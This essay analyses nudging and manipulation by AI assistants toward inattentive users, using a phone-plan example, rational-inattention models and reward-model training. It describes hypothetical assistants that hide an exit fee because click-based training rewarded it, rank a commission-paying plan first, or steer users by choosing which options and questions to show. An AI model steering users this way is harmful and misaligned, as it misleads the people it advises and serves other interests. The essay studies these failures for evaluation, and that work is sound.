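# Nudging and manipulation by AI assistants when users pay little attention

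## Nudges, manipulation and limited attention

A nudge is a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people choose, without removing any option or greatly changing what the options cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word in their 2008 book *Nudge*, along with a wider term, choice architecture, for how someone selects, orders, words and preselects the options another person chooses from. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) explains that banning or taxing unhealthy food is not a nudge, because a ban removes an option and a tax changes its price.

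Manipulation is a looser term, used mostly as a criticism, for influence that neither forces someone nor offers them honest reasons. Many nudges also work without force or argument, so philosophers have disagreed for years about whether nudging is manipulative. The question now arises in ordinary conversations with AI assistants, which people ask what to buy, where to travel or how to save, because every recommendation an assistant gives involves some choice architecture.

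A user asks an assistant to find a new mobile phone plan. Forty plans are on sale. The assistant names three, describes each in a line, marks the first as its suggestion and offers to make the switch. The user reads the first line and agrees, but might have bought a different plan if the layout had been different. Steering is a neutral term for any change in a user's choice that results from how the assistant presents the options. It includes both honest help and manipulation, which are difficult to tell apart.

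### Defaults, framing and simplification

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. The best-known evidence comes from American workplace pensions. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its savings plan automatically on 1 April 1998. Before that date, employees had to join by form or phone and choose a contribution rate and an investment fund. Afterwards, new employees who did nothing saved 3% of their pay in a money market fund, though they could change this or leave at any time. About 86% of the staff hired under the new rule took part, against 37% of those hired in the year before it at the same tenure. The figure usually quoted for the earlier hires is 49%, but it understates the effect because they had been at the company about a year longer by then, and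 participation rises with tenure.

The default contribution rate also appears to have led some employees to save less. Among participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3%, compared with about a tenth of other participants. Many of those at the default rate would otherwise have saved nothing, so they gained. But Madrian and Shea calculated that the 48.5% of new staff who saved only because of automatic enrolment, and the 4.4% who would have chosen 3% without any default, should together have put about 53% of new staff at that rate. The actual figure was 65%. The rest would apparently have joined anyway at a different rate, in most cases a higher one. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees reading the default as investment advice from the company. The second explanation also fits the phone plan well, because a user who asked for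 advice has good reason to treat a preselected plan as advice.

Framing means describing the same facts in one of several equivalent ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Frey and Ethayarajh trace the finding to a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues and describe the difference in consent as large. Both descriptions are true, so a check for false statements would pass both. An assistant can likewise write that a plan's data allowance "covers you ten months out of twelve" or that it "leaves you short two months a year".

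Simplification means leaving out options or facts so that a choice takes less effort. An assistant might cut a list of forty plans to three, which most users would welcome. The evidence here is more indirect. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, a review of randomised field trials, found that making an option more convenient, or highlighting it, changed behaviour more than messages about what other people do. (Sludge is friction that makes an action harder than it needs to be.) That result concerns effort in general and doesn't isolate the effect of dropping options from a list. Simplification also strains the definition of a nudge, because the thirty-seven missing plans are still on the market but are hardly available to a user who will look nowhere else.

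Researchers disagree sharply about the average size of nudge effects. A much-cited meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues estimated it at *d* = 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) argues that this estimate is too high. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates the average effect across published studies. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence of an effect after correcting for this.

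Neither number is a good guide to the effect of a particular nudge. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that a single average over such different interventions is at best the centre of a wide range of effects. An average near zero is compatible with a gap of 49 percentage points in one company's pension plan, so anyone judging an assistant has to examine that assistant directly.

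### Why a sensible person leaves most facts unread

People have limited attention when examining options takes time and effort, so they examine only some of what is relevant. This needn't involve carelessness. Economists who work on rational inattention treat information as something that takes time and effort to acquire, and some of it isn't worth that effort.

Suppose reading the terms of one phone plan takes five minutes, so reading forty would take more than three hours. After reading five, the user guesses that the best of the other thirty-five might save another dollar a month. Many reasonable people would stop there, because reading the rest would take nearly three hours and might save only twelve dollars a year.

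The user has to guess from the pages already read whether the rest are worth reading. If those five plans were a fair sample of the market, the user loses little by stopping early, but if someone picked them because they pay the highest commission, the same sensible rule could leave the user much worse off. The five descriptions might not reveal how the plans were chosen. Whoever selects what the user sees therefore has power over the result without lying or blocking access to anything, and that power grows as it gets harder to look elsewhere.

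The handbook chapter *Behavioral Industrial Organization* attributes the lasting confusion in many consumer finance markets to consumers' limited attention, together with firms' weak incentive to educate them and often substantial incentive to obfuscate. On this account, competition doesn't reliably reduce confusion, because a firm may earn more from a confused customer than from an informed one.

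### Libertarian paternalism and choice engines

If inattentive people will follow the layout anyway, one response is to design it for their benefit. Thaler and Sunstein called this libertarian paternalism in a 2003 article in the *American Economic Review*, developed it the same year in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, and defended it at length in their book *Nudge*. The view is paternalist because it lets institutions steer people towards what will make them better off, "as judged by themselves", and libertarian because people stay free to choose otherwise. The standard example is automatic enrolment, which gives a pension to employees who keep putting off the form but lets anyone who doesn't want one opt out.

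Defenders of nudging often argue that influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car where passengers are bound to bump into one another. One man takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. This reply seems right. Some phone plan still has to come first in the list, so coming first can't be wrong in itself, but the assistant's developer needs a reason for putting a particular plan there.

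*Brave new world?* (Sunstein, 2025) starts from a different problem, which is that the same nudge reaches people who differ. Households on average would pay to receive reports on their energy use, but some would pay not to get them. Calorie labels seem to have less effect on people with self-control problems, whom they are meant to help, than on other people. A nudge can therefore shift average behaviour in the intended direction and still leave people worse off overall.

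His remedy is personalisation, through what he calls choice engines. The chooser provides some information about himself and his preferences and receives one or a few recommendations. For example, someone who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and has eight hours of battery life gets a few that fit. Choice engines may or may not use AI. Sunstein first set out the idea in a 2024 article, *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, and in *Liberal AI* (2026) he defends it as a way to respect autonomy and dignity as well as welfare.

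Choice engines vary in how paternalistic they are. One that only offers a menu suited to the chooser need not be paternalistic. Sunstein calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it puts real obstacles in front of certain options, such as "are you sure?" queries or extra clicks, and highly paternalistic if it forbids those options or makes them extremely hard to choose. By the definition at the start of this section, a highly paternalistic engine is not nudging, and a moderately paternalistic one is a borderline case that depends on how many clicks it requires.

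Sunstein is optimistic about these engines, but he lists ways they can go wrong. Self-interested companies may run them and exploit the biases they were supposed to correct. A retirement engine could enrol people in plans with high fees. The AI may have biases of its own, perhaps including some that nobody has named yet. An engine may also deceive or manipulate users, and Sunstein wants legal safeguards against this.

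One of his examples shows how much depends on what the user already knows. In 2024 he told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked which breed to get. It listed eight breeds, starting with the golden retriever, and gave most of them a phrase or two of praise. He called the answer excellent and said it almost perfectly matched his tastes. He also said he knows a lot about dogs, so he could judge what the list included and what it left out. A user who knew nothing about dogs would have received the same list, but couldn't have told whether it was good without doing the research that the question was meant to avoid.

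### What an assistant adds to a form or a shop shelf

An AI assistant can select, order and word options for one person during a conversation, using what that person has just said and what it has stored from earlier. If a user mentions a tight budget, the assistant may list the cheapest phone plan first. If a user mentions an elderly mother abroad, it may show a plan with international calls and add a sentence about staying in touch. By contrast, a pension form presents the same default to every new employee, and a supermarket shelf shows every shopper the same products at the same height.

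A good shop assistant does this, and it directly addresses the mismatch that worries Sunstein in mass nudges. It also shows the system where a given person is easy to influence. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm*, argue that greater personalisation largely explains both why algorithms are useful to consumers and why they harm consumers who lack information or have behavioural biases. The sentence about the mother could help the user notice a real need, or it could persuade someone who already phones her free over the internet to buy a more expensive plan.

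Conversation also changes what people can find out about their options. A shopper can see the rest of the shelf and an employee can compare forms with a colleague, but an assistant's users don't see each other's answers, and the forty plans may never appear on the screen. Unlike the shopper, though, the user can ask what was left out, with almost no effort. This may not help inattentive users much, since they are unlikely to think of asking.

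The steering may also begin in the text an assistant reads. Frey and Ethayarajh examined more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers, and measured how much a listing's text helped a language model predict whether an AI agent would select the item. After ChatGPT's release, this measure rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest rise possible, while a study with human readers found little or no change in what the listings offered them. The data are observational and can't show that sellers intended the change, but they are consistent with product descriptions adapting to AI readers. An assistant with no stake in the sale could pass a seller's nudge on to its user, who would see only the recommendation.

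### Two questions about manipulation

People who argue over whether the phone-plan assistant manipulates its user are often arguing about two questions at once, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and what, if anything, they have in common. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, when it is wrong, why.

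Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Among other accounts, they have proposed that manipulation bypasses reason, that it is a kind of trickery, and that it is a kind of pressure. Calling an influence a nudge doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. Even a nudge that only supplies accurate information might manipulate through the selection of that information. Nutrition figures on a packet, for example, may lead a shopper to think about health when she would otherwise have thought about taste. An assistant that reports each plan's price but never its coverage may similarly lead a user to think about price instead of coverage.

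How we define manipulation and whether we think it is always wrong constrain each other. If manipulation includes every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anyone. Charm would be illegitimate, and so would putting salad at eye level to encourage people to choose it. Few people accept that, so either the definition must be narrower or manipulation must sometimes be acceptable. Several writers take the second view, arguing that a nudge can be manipulative and still justified, for instance because it does enough good.

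Judging an assistant's behaviour to be manipulative is therefore not enough to conclude that it must stop, and behaviour that isn't manipulative can still be bad for users. For example, if an assistant lists a poor plan first because its price data are six months old, on most accounts it hasn't manipulated the user, but the user still pays too much.

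## Choosing what to compare the assistant's presentation with

An answer steered a user if the user would have chosen differently after seeing some other answer. That other answer is the comparison presentation. An evaluator has to pick it before measuring steering, and which one they pick can determine whether the original answer counts as steering.

### Two phone plans and four answers

A user asks an assistant for a cheaper phone plan and mentions moving abroad in ten months, after which the plan will be useless. Two of the forty plans on sale are worth considering. Plan A costs £18 a month with no contract. Plan B costs £15 a month for 24 months, and a customer who leaves early owes half of the remaining payments.

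Over ten months, A costs £180. B costs £255, made up of £150 in monthly payments and £105 for half of the fourteen remaining payments, so A saves this user £75. B is a reasonable plan for other people, because it is cheaper for anyone who stays longer than about seventeen months and saves £72 over the full two years.

The assistant might answer in any of four ways.

1. The reasoned answer puts A first and explains that B's exit fee would make it £75 dearer over ten months.
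2. The preselected answer arrives with A already ticked and gives no reason.
3. The click-trained answer puts B first under the heading "cheapest at £15 a month", with the exit fee one click away. Nobody at the developer decided to tuck the fee away. Training rewarded answers that users clicked on, and this layout got more clicks.
4. The commission answer is word for word the same as the click-trained one, but B comes first because its seller pays the developer a commission.

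Every statement in the four answers is true, and both plans are available in each case. A user who reads only the first line will choose plan A if shown the reasoned or preselected answer, and plan B if shown the click-trained or commission answer.

### Whether unavoidable influence is innocent

The developer could defend all four by arguing that some plan has to come first, so influence is unavoidable and nobody deserves blame for it. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, quotes a similar argument from Sunstein's 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence*, which holds that nudges are inevitable and that it is "pointless to wish them away". Sunstein's conclusion is more modest than the developer's. He rejects objections to nudging in general but accepts that particular nudges are wrong, especially when they serve illicit ends.

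Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every influence innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded train, where inevitable jostling doesn't excuse a deliberate shove. The entry (revised March 2026) credits Massimo Renzo and Thomas Douglas with similar arguments. In *The Mere Substitution Defence of nudging works for neurointerventions too*, Douglas (2022) examines the claim that a nudge is acceptable because it merely replaces one influence with another of the same kind. He argues that if this justifies ordinary nudges, it also justifies a neurochemical intervention that seems plainly wrong. Brain chemistry already affects every choice, so a drug that altered it could also pass for a substitution, and a defence that permits such a drug is too permissive.

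The train case differs from the phone plan in one respect, because the passenger could have left out the shove, whereas an assistant that makes a recommendation has to put something first. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, examine how far this kind of inevitability supports the defence. They grant that surroundings always influence choices, but call the point trivial, since nobody denies it. They argue that paternalism is avoidable, because a cafeteria manager can arrange the food for profit or at random, and that nudging is avoidable too, because she can put the desserts so far away that fetching one takes real effort.

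One version of the argument still holds, depending on what the designer knows. Ivanković and Moles imagine Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who can predict what customers will eat under every possible layout, including a random one and the one she inherited. Whichever layout she uses, she is choosing a result. A customer who complains that she influenced him has no special grievance, because she could not have avoided it. Naïve Bill, by contrast, knows the effect of only one layout. He could have declined to use it, so the customer's complaint against him stands.

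A developer that has tested its layouts on thousands of users is in Carolyn's position. It can no longer be faulted merely because its answer affected the choice. But if it knows which plan that order leads users to buy, it also can't excuse the order as a product of chance or the training process. Ivanković and Moles add that their argument favours no particular direction, so it doesn't help the developer explain why B comes first.

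Koralus disputes the inevitability claim. He points out that researchers have had to work hard to find framing effects of any size, and that for many choices a wide range of wordings gives about the same results. In those cases, there is little steering to justify. He also objects that the claim erases the difference between acting and failing to act, which a liberal government needs because it must leave many things alone. This objection has less force when applied to an assistant, because the user asked for a recommendation and withholding one isn't a way of respecting them.

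### Four candidates for the comparison

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the measured effect of a chatbot depends on the assumed alternative, which can change even the direction of the effect. In the phone plan example, if the user now pays £30 a month with no contract, keeping that plan for ten months would cost £300, so an answer that leads them to B saves them £45. If they now pay £22 a month, keeping that plan would cost £220, and the same answer costs them an extra £35.

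The gap also matters in law. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause people to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that defines "otherwise". He thinks no comparison is correct in itself, but to assess the effect of chatbots on society, he would compare what people do with what they would have done without chatbots. Judging a presentation requires a narrower comparison, between different answers from the same assistant.

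Even the full list, which looks like the most neutral candidate, reflects somebody's choice of how to sort it. Suppose it shows all forty plans by monthly price, as comparison sites often do, with the contract terms behind a link. B is at the top, so users who read only the first few lines will mostly take it. The click-trained answer then hardly changes what they do, while the reasoned answer moves them to A. Compared with this list, only the helpful answer counts as steering, even though the other one is misleading.

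Random order removes that bias. Order affects even important choices. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022) describes the effect of candidates' positions on ballot papers as small but well documented. Suppose a hundred users are all leaving in ten months. Twenty work out the total cost and take A, twenty go by the monthly price and take B, and sixty take whichever comes first. Tossing a coin for first place gives each plan fifty users on average, whereas a plan that is always first gets eighty. Putting a plan first therefore raises its share by 30 percentage points compared with random order, but this comparison doesn't show which plan is better for users. Random order also harms some users, because on average it sends thirty of the sixty inattentive ones to B, which costs them an extra £75 each. On Ivanković and Moles's view, a developer who knows this has chosen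 that outcome.

The user's stated criteria indicate which plan the assistant's presentation should favour. This user asked for something cheaper and mentioned the move, which together put A first. By this standard, the reasoned answer doesn't steer the user. The preselected answer leads to the same plan, though the user doesn't learn why. The click-trained and commission answers steer towards B. The weakness of this comparison is that people state few of their criteria and state them loosely. "Cheaper" might mean a lower monthly bill to someone short of cash this winter, and if the user had never mentioned the move, the assistant would have had no reason to prefer A.

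Users' reasonable expectations can fill some of those gaps. Someone who tells an adviser about a move expects the adviser to take it into account, and expects "cheapest" to mean cheapest for them. They probably also expect that nobody has paid to be listed first, and may not notice if somebody has. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) found that most participants in its experiments failed to detect the promotion of sponsored books. But expectations adapt. If every assistant sold the first place in its answers, users would learn to expect that, and the commission answer would stop counting as steering. Reasonable expectations therefore have to be the ones an offer of advice entitles people to have, whatever they have learned to put up with.

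| Comparison presentation | Reasoned answer | Preselected answer | Click-trained and commission answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list by monthly price | Steers towards A | Steers towards A | Little or no steering |
| Random order | Steers towards A | Steers towards A | Steers towards B |
| User's stated criteria | No steering | No steering in the choice, but no reason given | Steers towards B |
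| Reasonable expectations | No steering | Little or none, depending on whether users expect a reason | Steers towards B |

Another approach is to compare the assistant with a procedure that people already trust. For political opinions, the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that an AI system's influence should resemble that of a deliberative poll, in which randomly sampled citizens hold structured discussions of policy and organisers measure their views before and after. A deliberative poll is impractical for a choice like a phone contract. The nearest equivalent is a competent adviser with no stake in the sale, who would presumably say much the same as the reasoned answer.

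For a request like this one, the user's stated criteria are the best comparison, with reasonable expectations to settle what the user left open. Of the four candidates, only these two depend on what the user wanted from the assistant. Random order is still useful for measuring how strongly position affects choices, provided the evaluator reports the comparison along with the number, since a result such as "steers by 30 points" means little to a reader who doesn't know what the alternative was.

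None of the comparisons distinguishes the click-trained answer from the commission answer, because the user sees the same words in both. They can differ only in why B comes first. Whether that reason affects whether the answer is manipulative depends partly on whether manipulation requires intention, which philosophers dispute.

### Why declining to simplify also steers

A developer can't avoid the problem by having the assistant show every option and recommend none. Koralus explains that people face two dangers as choices multiply. They may lose agency by becoming too overwhelmed to pursue their aims effectively. Or they may hand their choices to systems that frame and filter them, and lose autonomy because the priorities that determine where they end up are no longer their own.

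A user who sees all forty plans will probably read a few entries and choose by monthly price, or give up and keep the old plan. Both outcomes are predictable, and neither results from weighing the options.

Forcing a decision doesn't avoid this. An employer could drop the pension default and make every employee choose before continuing. Koralus notes that this is partly coercive, and that the order of the two options on the form could still influence the choice. He also finds it entirely plausible that handling every choice this carefully would overtax people's attention. So some choices have to rely on defaults, and if an assistant declines to set one, whoever ordered the list of options sets it instead.

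### Asking questions instead of recommending

Koralus's own solution is for assistants to prompt inquiry. He observes that a question can change someone's mind and still leave the new view fully theirs, wherever the question came from. He argues that people aim for a judgement that would hold up under a suitable range of further questions, a state he calls erotetic equilibrium. In his view, an assistant should act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the central questions and leaves the student to answer them.

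His example of failure involves a food delivery app. A diner in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after long reflection. A banner announcing today's most popular dish makes him briefly worry about missing out, and he orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection. The banner only supplied information, but it drew him away from a habit that served him well.

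In the phone case, the assistant might ask, "What would each plan cost you by the time you move?" A user who works that out will probably choose A and know why. But the user has already supplied the relevant fact, and with only £75 at stake, many people would rather the assistant did the sum than helped them work it out themselves. Koralus's proposal seems better suited to choices where people haven't yet decided what they want.

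He concedes that merely asking questions guarantees nothing, since a sophist can look much like a philosopher. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) makes this worry precise with a mathematical model, but includes no experiment on users. In the model, an assistant sorts the available items into groups and asks the user which group they prefer. The user can learn only the average value of each group, picks the group with the highest average, and answers further questions until one item is left. The assistant's owner earns a different amount from each item and doesn't know what the user values.

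Suppose four plans would save a user £90, £40, £10 and nothing. The assistant asks whether the user wants the £40 plan or one of the others. The others save £33 on average, so the user takes the £40 plan and never learns about the £90 one. If the assistant had offered the £90 plan first, the user would have taken it. Given the averages they saw, the user never regrets their answer.

In the model, no sequence of questions can lead the user to an item worth less to them than the average of the whole set, here £35, so the assistant cannot steer them to either of the two worst plans. But this holds only if the groups together include every item. If the assistant may hide items, and the user takes its suggestions at face value and cannot look elsewhere, its owner does best by showing only the item that pays the owner most. An inattentive user who never looks elsewhere comes close to meeting those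 conditions.

Banchio and colleagues find that the owner should randomise its recommendations, because any fixed order can fail badly with some users. In his popular account for Bocconi University, Banchio says such systems need some unpredictability to work properly. In the model, randomising protects the owner's payoff, and the items that pay the owner most are the most likely to come first. An assistant can therefore vary its order from user to user and still favour the products that pay its owner most.

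Questions therefore need a comparison presentation as much as recommendations do. Opening with "Would you like the lowest monthly price or more data?" points this user towards B, and the length of the contract may never come up. Opening with "Will you need the plan after you move?" points them towards A. By the user's stated criteria, the second question should come first, because the move is the only fact they volunteered and it changes which plan is cheaper.

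## Estimating what the user would choose with more attention

A comparison presentation shows whether an assistant's answer changed the user's choice, but not whether the change brought the user closer to their considered preference, meaning what they would prefer after attending to the relevant facts and thinking them over. The second question is easy to settle for the user who moves abroad in ten months, because plan A saves them £75 and the plans differ only in price. Developers rarely have such a simple calculation to rely on. They have records of what people clicked, and many of those people read very little. Inferring considered preferences from these clicks requires a model of how attention affects choice, and it assumes that such preferences exist, which some critics doubt.

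### A price for attention

The economist Christopher Sims developed the standard model of rational inattention in papers published in 2003 and 2006. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2011), Matějka and McKay applied it to choices between separate options, such as an employer deciding whom to hire. The employer starts with some beliefs about the candidates, asks only the interview questions that are worth the effort, and then picks whoever looks best.

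Matějka and McKay showed that someone who does this optimally chooses option *i* with probability

p_i = q_i · exp(u_i/λ) / Σ_j q_j · exp(u_j/λ)

Here u_i is the value of option *i* to the chooser, in pounds for the phone plans. The cost of attention, λ, is the price in pounds of one unit of information. The leaning before inspection, q_i, is how often the chooser would choose option *i* on average across the situations they think possible. When λ is close to zero, the chooser nearly always finds the best option, and when λ is very large, they learn almost nothing and their choices follow q.

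With two plans, the odds of choosing A are q_A/q_B multiplied by exp((u_A − u_B)/λ). Suppose λ is £75 and the user leans equally towards both plans. A is better by £75, so the odds are exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, and 73% of such users choose A.

A user can be rational and still get this wrong 27% of the time. Suppose the user initially thinks either plan is equally likely to be better by £75. A blind guess would lose them £37.50 on average. Finding out for certain would take attention worth λ times the natural logarithm of 2, or £52, which is more than the guess would lose. The best policy is to look briefly, since about £8 worth of attention raises the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 73% and cuts the expected loss to £20.

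If the assistant puts B first and this raises users' leaning towards B to 0.8, the odds of choosing A fall to a quarter of 2.7, or 0.68 to 1, and only 40% of users choose it. The table compares these users with more attentive ones, for whom λ is £18.75.

| Leaning before inspection | Share choosing A, λ = £75 | Share choosing A, λ = £18.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 73% | 98% |
| 0.8 towards B | 40% | 93% |
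| 0.8 towards A | 92% | over 99% |

Compared with a presentation that favours neither option, putting B first costs less attentive users about £24 each on average and more attentive users about £4. Putting A first leaves less attentive users about £14 better off and more attentive users about £1 better off. Whether the order helps or harms users, it affects the less attentive ones more. An average over all users can hide this, because a layout that barely affects most of them may cost a few of them a lot.

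A fourfold difference in λ is not extreme. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. How strongly people responded to the same difference in angle varied by a factor of six. This variation reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention, and judging angles is a different task from shopping, so it is only a rough guide to how much an assistant's users might differ.

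### Where the simple version goes wrong

Treating the assistant's presentation as a shift in q is a simplification, because in the full model q follows from the user's prior beliefs and λ. Suppose again that one of the plans is better by £75 and the user doesn't know which. A user with λ at £75 who is initially about 64% sure that B is better leans 0.8 towards B. A user with the same belief but λ at £18.75 leans only 0.64 towards B, since they expect to check. If A is in fact better, this second user chooses it 97% of the time, compared with 93% in the table.

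Less attentive users can also do worse than the table suggests. Once they are more than 73% sure that B is better, checking isn't worth any effort, so they always take B. If an answer leaves people 75% sure of B, every user with λ at £75 will take B, while 95% of those with λ at £18.75 will still find A. A small increase in the assistant's apparent confidence could therefore be enough to make the less attentive users stop checking entirely.

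The formula also depends on how the model measures the effort of getting information. Matějka and McKay base their measure on Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues showed in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2020) that other measures of effort lead to other choice rules. The percentages in the table are therefore illustrations. The general pattern, that leanings matter more when examining the options takes more effort, is easier to trust than any particular figure.

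### Designing a layout for someone who won't read much

If a developer knows which facts matter and roughly how much effort users need to find them, it can work out which facts to make easy to find. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) turned this idea into a method in *Optimal nudging*. They assume that people are resource-rational, meaning that they strike a near-optimal balance between the benefits of thinking and the time and effort it takes. They model a decision as a series of steps. At each step, the person either makes the effort to learn one more thing or stops and takes whatever looks best so far. A nudge changes how much effort some of those steps take.

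To find the best nudge, the designer describes the decision in this form, lists the possible changes, and states a goal. A computer then searches for the changes that best meet the goal. Callaway and colleagues wanted people to make better choices with less effort, so their goal was to maximize the value of the chosen option minus the effort spent thinking.

In a test of the method, 150 people recruited online worked through problems in which they chose between six gambles, each with three possible payouts. Some payouts were visible from the start, while others took one to four clicks to uncover, with a one-point penalty per click. The computer could remove six penalty points per problem, out of an average of 36 for uncovering everything. In half of the problems it made the reductions its model recommended, and in the other half it took two points off the penalty for uncovering each of three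 randomly chosen payouts.

Participants earned 89.66 points per problem with the recommended reductions and 81.55 with the random ones. With the recommended reductions, they chose better gambles (worth 93.14 points rather than 85.54) and spent slightly fewer points on clicks (3.48 rather than 3.99). Both groups of problems included some help, so the experiment shows that it matters which facts take fewer points to reveal, but it doesn't measure how much people gain compared with no help.

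In a follow-up published in 2023, the same researchers asked people to choose between baskets of prizes. Cherep, Maes and Singh later reanalysed the results in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) to compare people with language models. In one experiment, the computer uncovered six values on the board for free. People earned about 163 points when it picked all six at random, 170 when three of them were the most extreme values on the board, and 174 when the researchers' model picked those three. Showing people the most extreme values therefore produced about 60% of the model's improvement over random selection.

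In another experiment, researchers marked one basket as the default. People chose that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it wasn't marked. Their earnings rose from about 161 to 175 points because the researchers had made the basket with the most prizes the default. But people accepted the default at the outset about as often when it wasn't the best basket as when it was, which gives little reason to think they would have caught a bad default.

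The method has two limits that matter for an assistant. In the laboratory, participants' clicks showed each step of their thinking, but a developer has to guess what users consider and how much effort that takes. The search for the best nudge also used the true payouts, and a developer that knows the true value of each option could often just tell the user which one is best and why, as the reasoned answer does for the phone plans.

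The method also doesn't guarantee a benevolent goal. Callaway and colleagues point out that a designer could maximise the chance that people pick one particular option. The computer would then make it easy to see facts that favour this option and facts that count against its rivals. The click-trained answer has much the same effect, since it shows B's low monthly price immediately but leaves the exit fee a click away. Callaway and colleagues see an advantage in requiring the designer to write the goal down, as their approach does. An evaluator who could read that goal would learn a good deal about the assistant.

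### People who choose the same plan either way

Suppose the developer knows none of the true values and has only its records. When B came first, 60% of the less attentive users chose it. The developer would be wrong to conclude that they preferred B, since A was better for every one of them. Had A come first, the same reasoning would have led the developer to conclude that they preferred A.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, propose relying on people whose choices don't depend on the frame. A frame is any feature of the presentation that has no bearing on what people want. Their example is a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. Suppose 40% give permission when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out. The 40% who opt in presumably want to share their data and the 35% who opt out presumably don't, since both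 groups chose against the default. The remaining 25% follow the default.

The company needs to show each customer only one of the two versions, as long as it assigns the versions at random and assumes that the default pulls everyone it affects in the same direction. Among the 75% of customers whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 40 out of 75, or 53%, want to share. Among all customers, the proportion who want to share could be anywhere between 40% and 65%, because the company can't tell what the default-followers want from their choices.

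Goldin and Reck have several ways of narrowing that range. One is to assume that default-followers want the same things as consistent choosers of a similar age, income and so on. Another is to vary how carefully people choose, for example by putting some of them under time pressure, which makes them more likely to follow the default without changing what they want. Applying their methods to pension enrolment, they found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want the pension, so default-followers' preferences can differ from other people's. They concluded that, on plausible assumptions, most employees preferred to be in the plan, but that those likely to leave the firm within two years were more likely than others to prefer not to join.

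The approach assumes that people who choose the same option under every frame prefer it. Goldin and Reck call this the consistency principle, and they acknowledge that it fails when people make the same mistake every time. This can easily happen, as the earlier phone plan example shows. Sixty of the hundred users took whichever plan came first. An analyst who looked only at the other forty would find that twenty chose A and twenty chose B, and would report an even split. But all hundred would save £75 with A. The twenty who always choose B do so only because neither layout shows them the exit fee.

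A developer could reduce this problem by testing a layout that displays the exit fee prominently, as well as layouts that only reorder the plans. Users who switched to A once they saw the fee would no longer count as consistent. The estimate can only correct for mistakes that at least one tested layout prevents.

People may follow a default because they have good reason to avoid the trouble of choosing, or by mistake, and records of who followed it are compatible with both explanations. In a later paper on pension defaults, Goldin and Reck show that the best policy depends on which explanation is right. The employer should pick the default that the fewest people will want to leave if they have good reason to follow it, but should get them to choose actively if they are making a mistake. For an assistant, the corresponding options are recommending a plan outright and asking the user a question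 first.

### What a reward model learns from people who skim

AI developers face the same problem on a much larger scale when they train assistants on human feedback. People see two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that the odds of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores. Xing shows what this leaves out. Taking logarithms in Matějka and McKay's formula splits the choice between the phone plans into two parts:

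ln(p_A/p_B) = ln(q_A/q_B) + (u_A − u_B)/λ

The first part is the leaning, and the second is the difference in value divided by the cost of attention, λ. A standard reward model uses only the total and treats all of it as value. When B comes first and 40% of users choose A, the total is −0.39. An analyst who knew that λ was £75 but ignored the leaning would conclude that B was £29 better, when it is actually £75 worse.

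Even without any leaning, a narrow majority can have more than one explanation. A 73% vote for A could mean that A is £75 better and users barely looked, or that A is £18.75 better and users looked four times as readily. In Xing's terms, a comparison can be hard because the options are close or because the difference is hidden. This matters most for fluent but subtly misleading answers, where the vote might be nearly even despite a serious fault.

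Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't solve this. Xing proves that any set of values and any costs of attention could produce exactly the same votes, given the right leanings. Even with no leanings and a known cost of attention, votes from inattentive people carry little information. When the difference between two options is small relative to the cost of attention, λ, quadrupling λ means a developer needs about sixteen times as many votes to establish which option is better.

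Uneven attention can also lead a reward model to rank options in the wrong order, even when most votes go to the better option in each pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. A wins 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, because its advantages over both are hard to see. B wins 88% against C, because C's faults are obvious next to B. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of these three comparisons ranks B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. No single set of scores can reproduce all three results, because some differences take more attention to notice than others.

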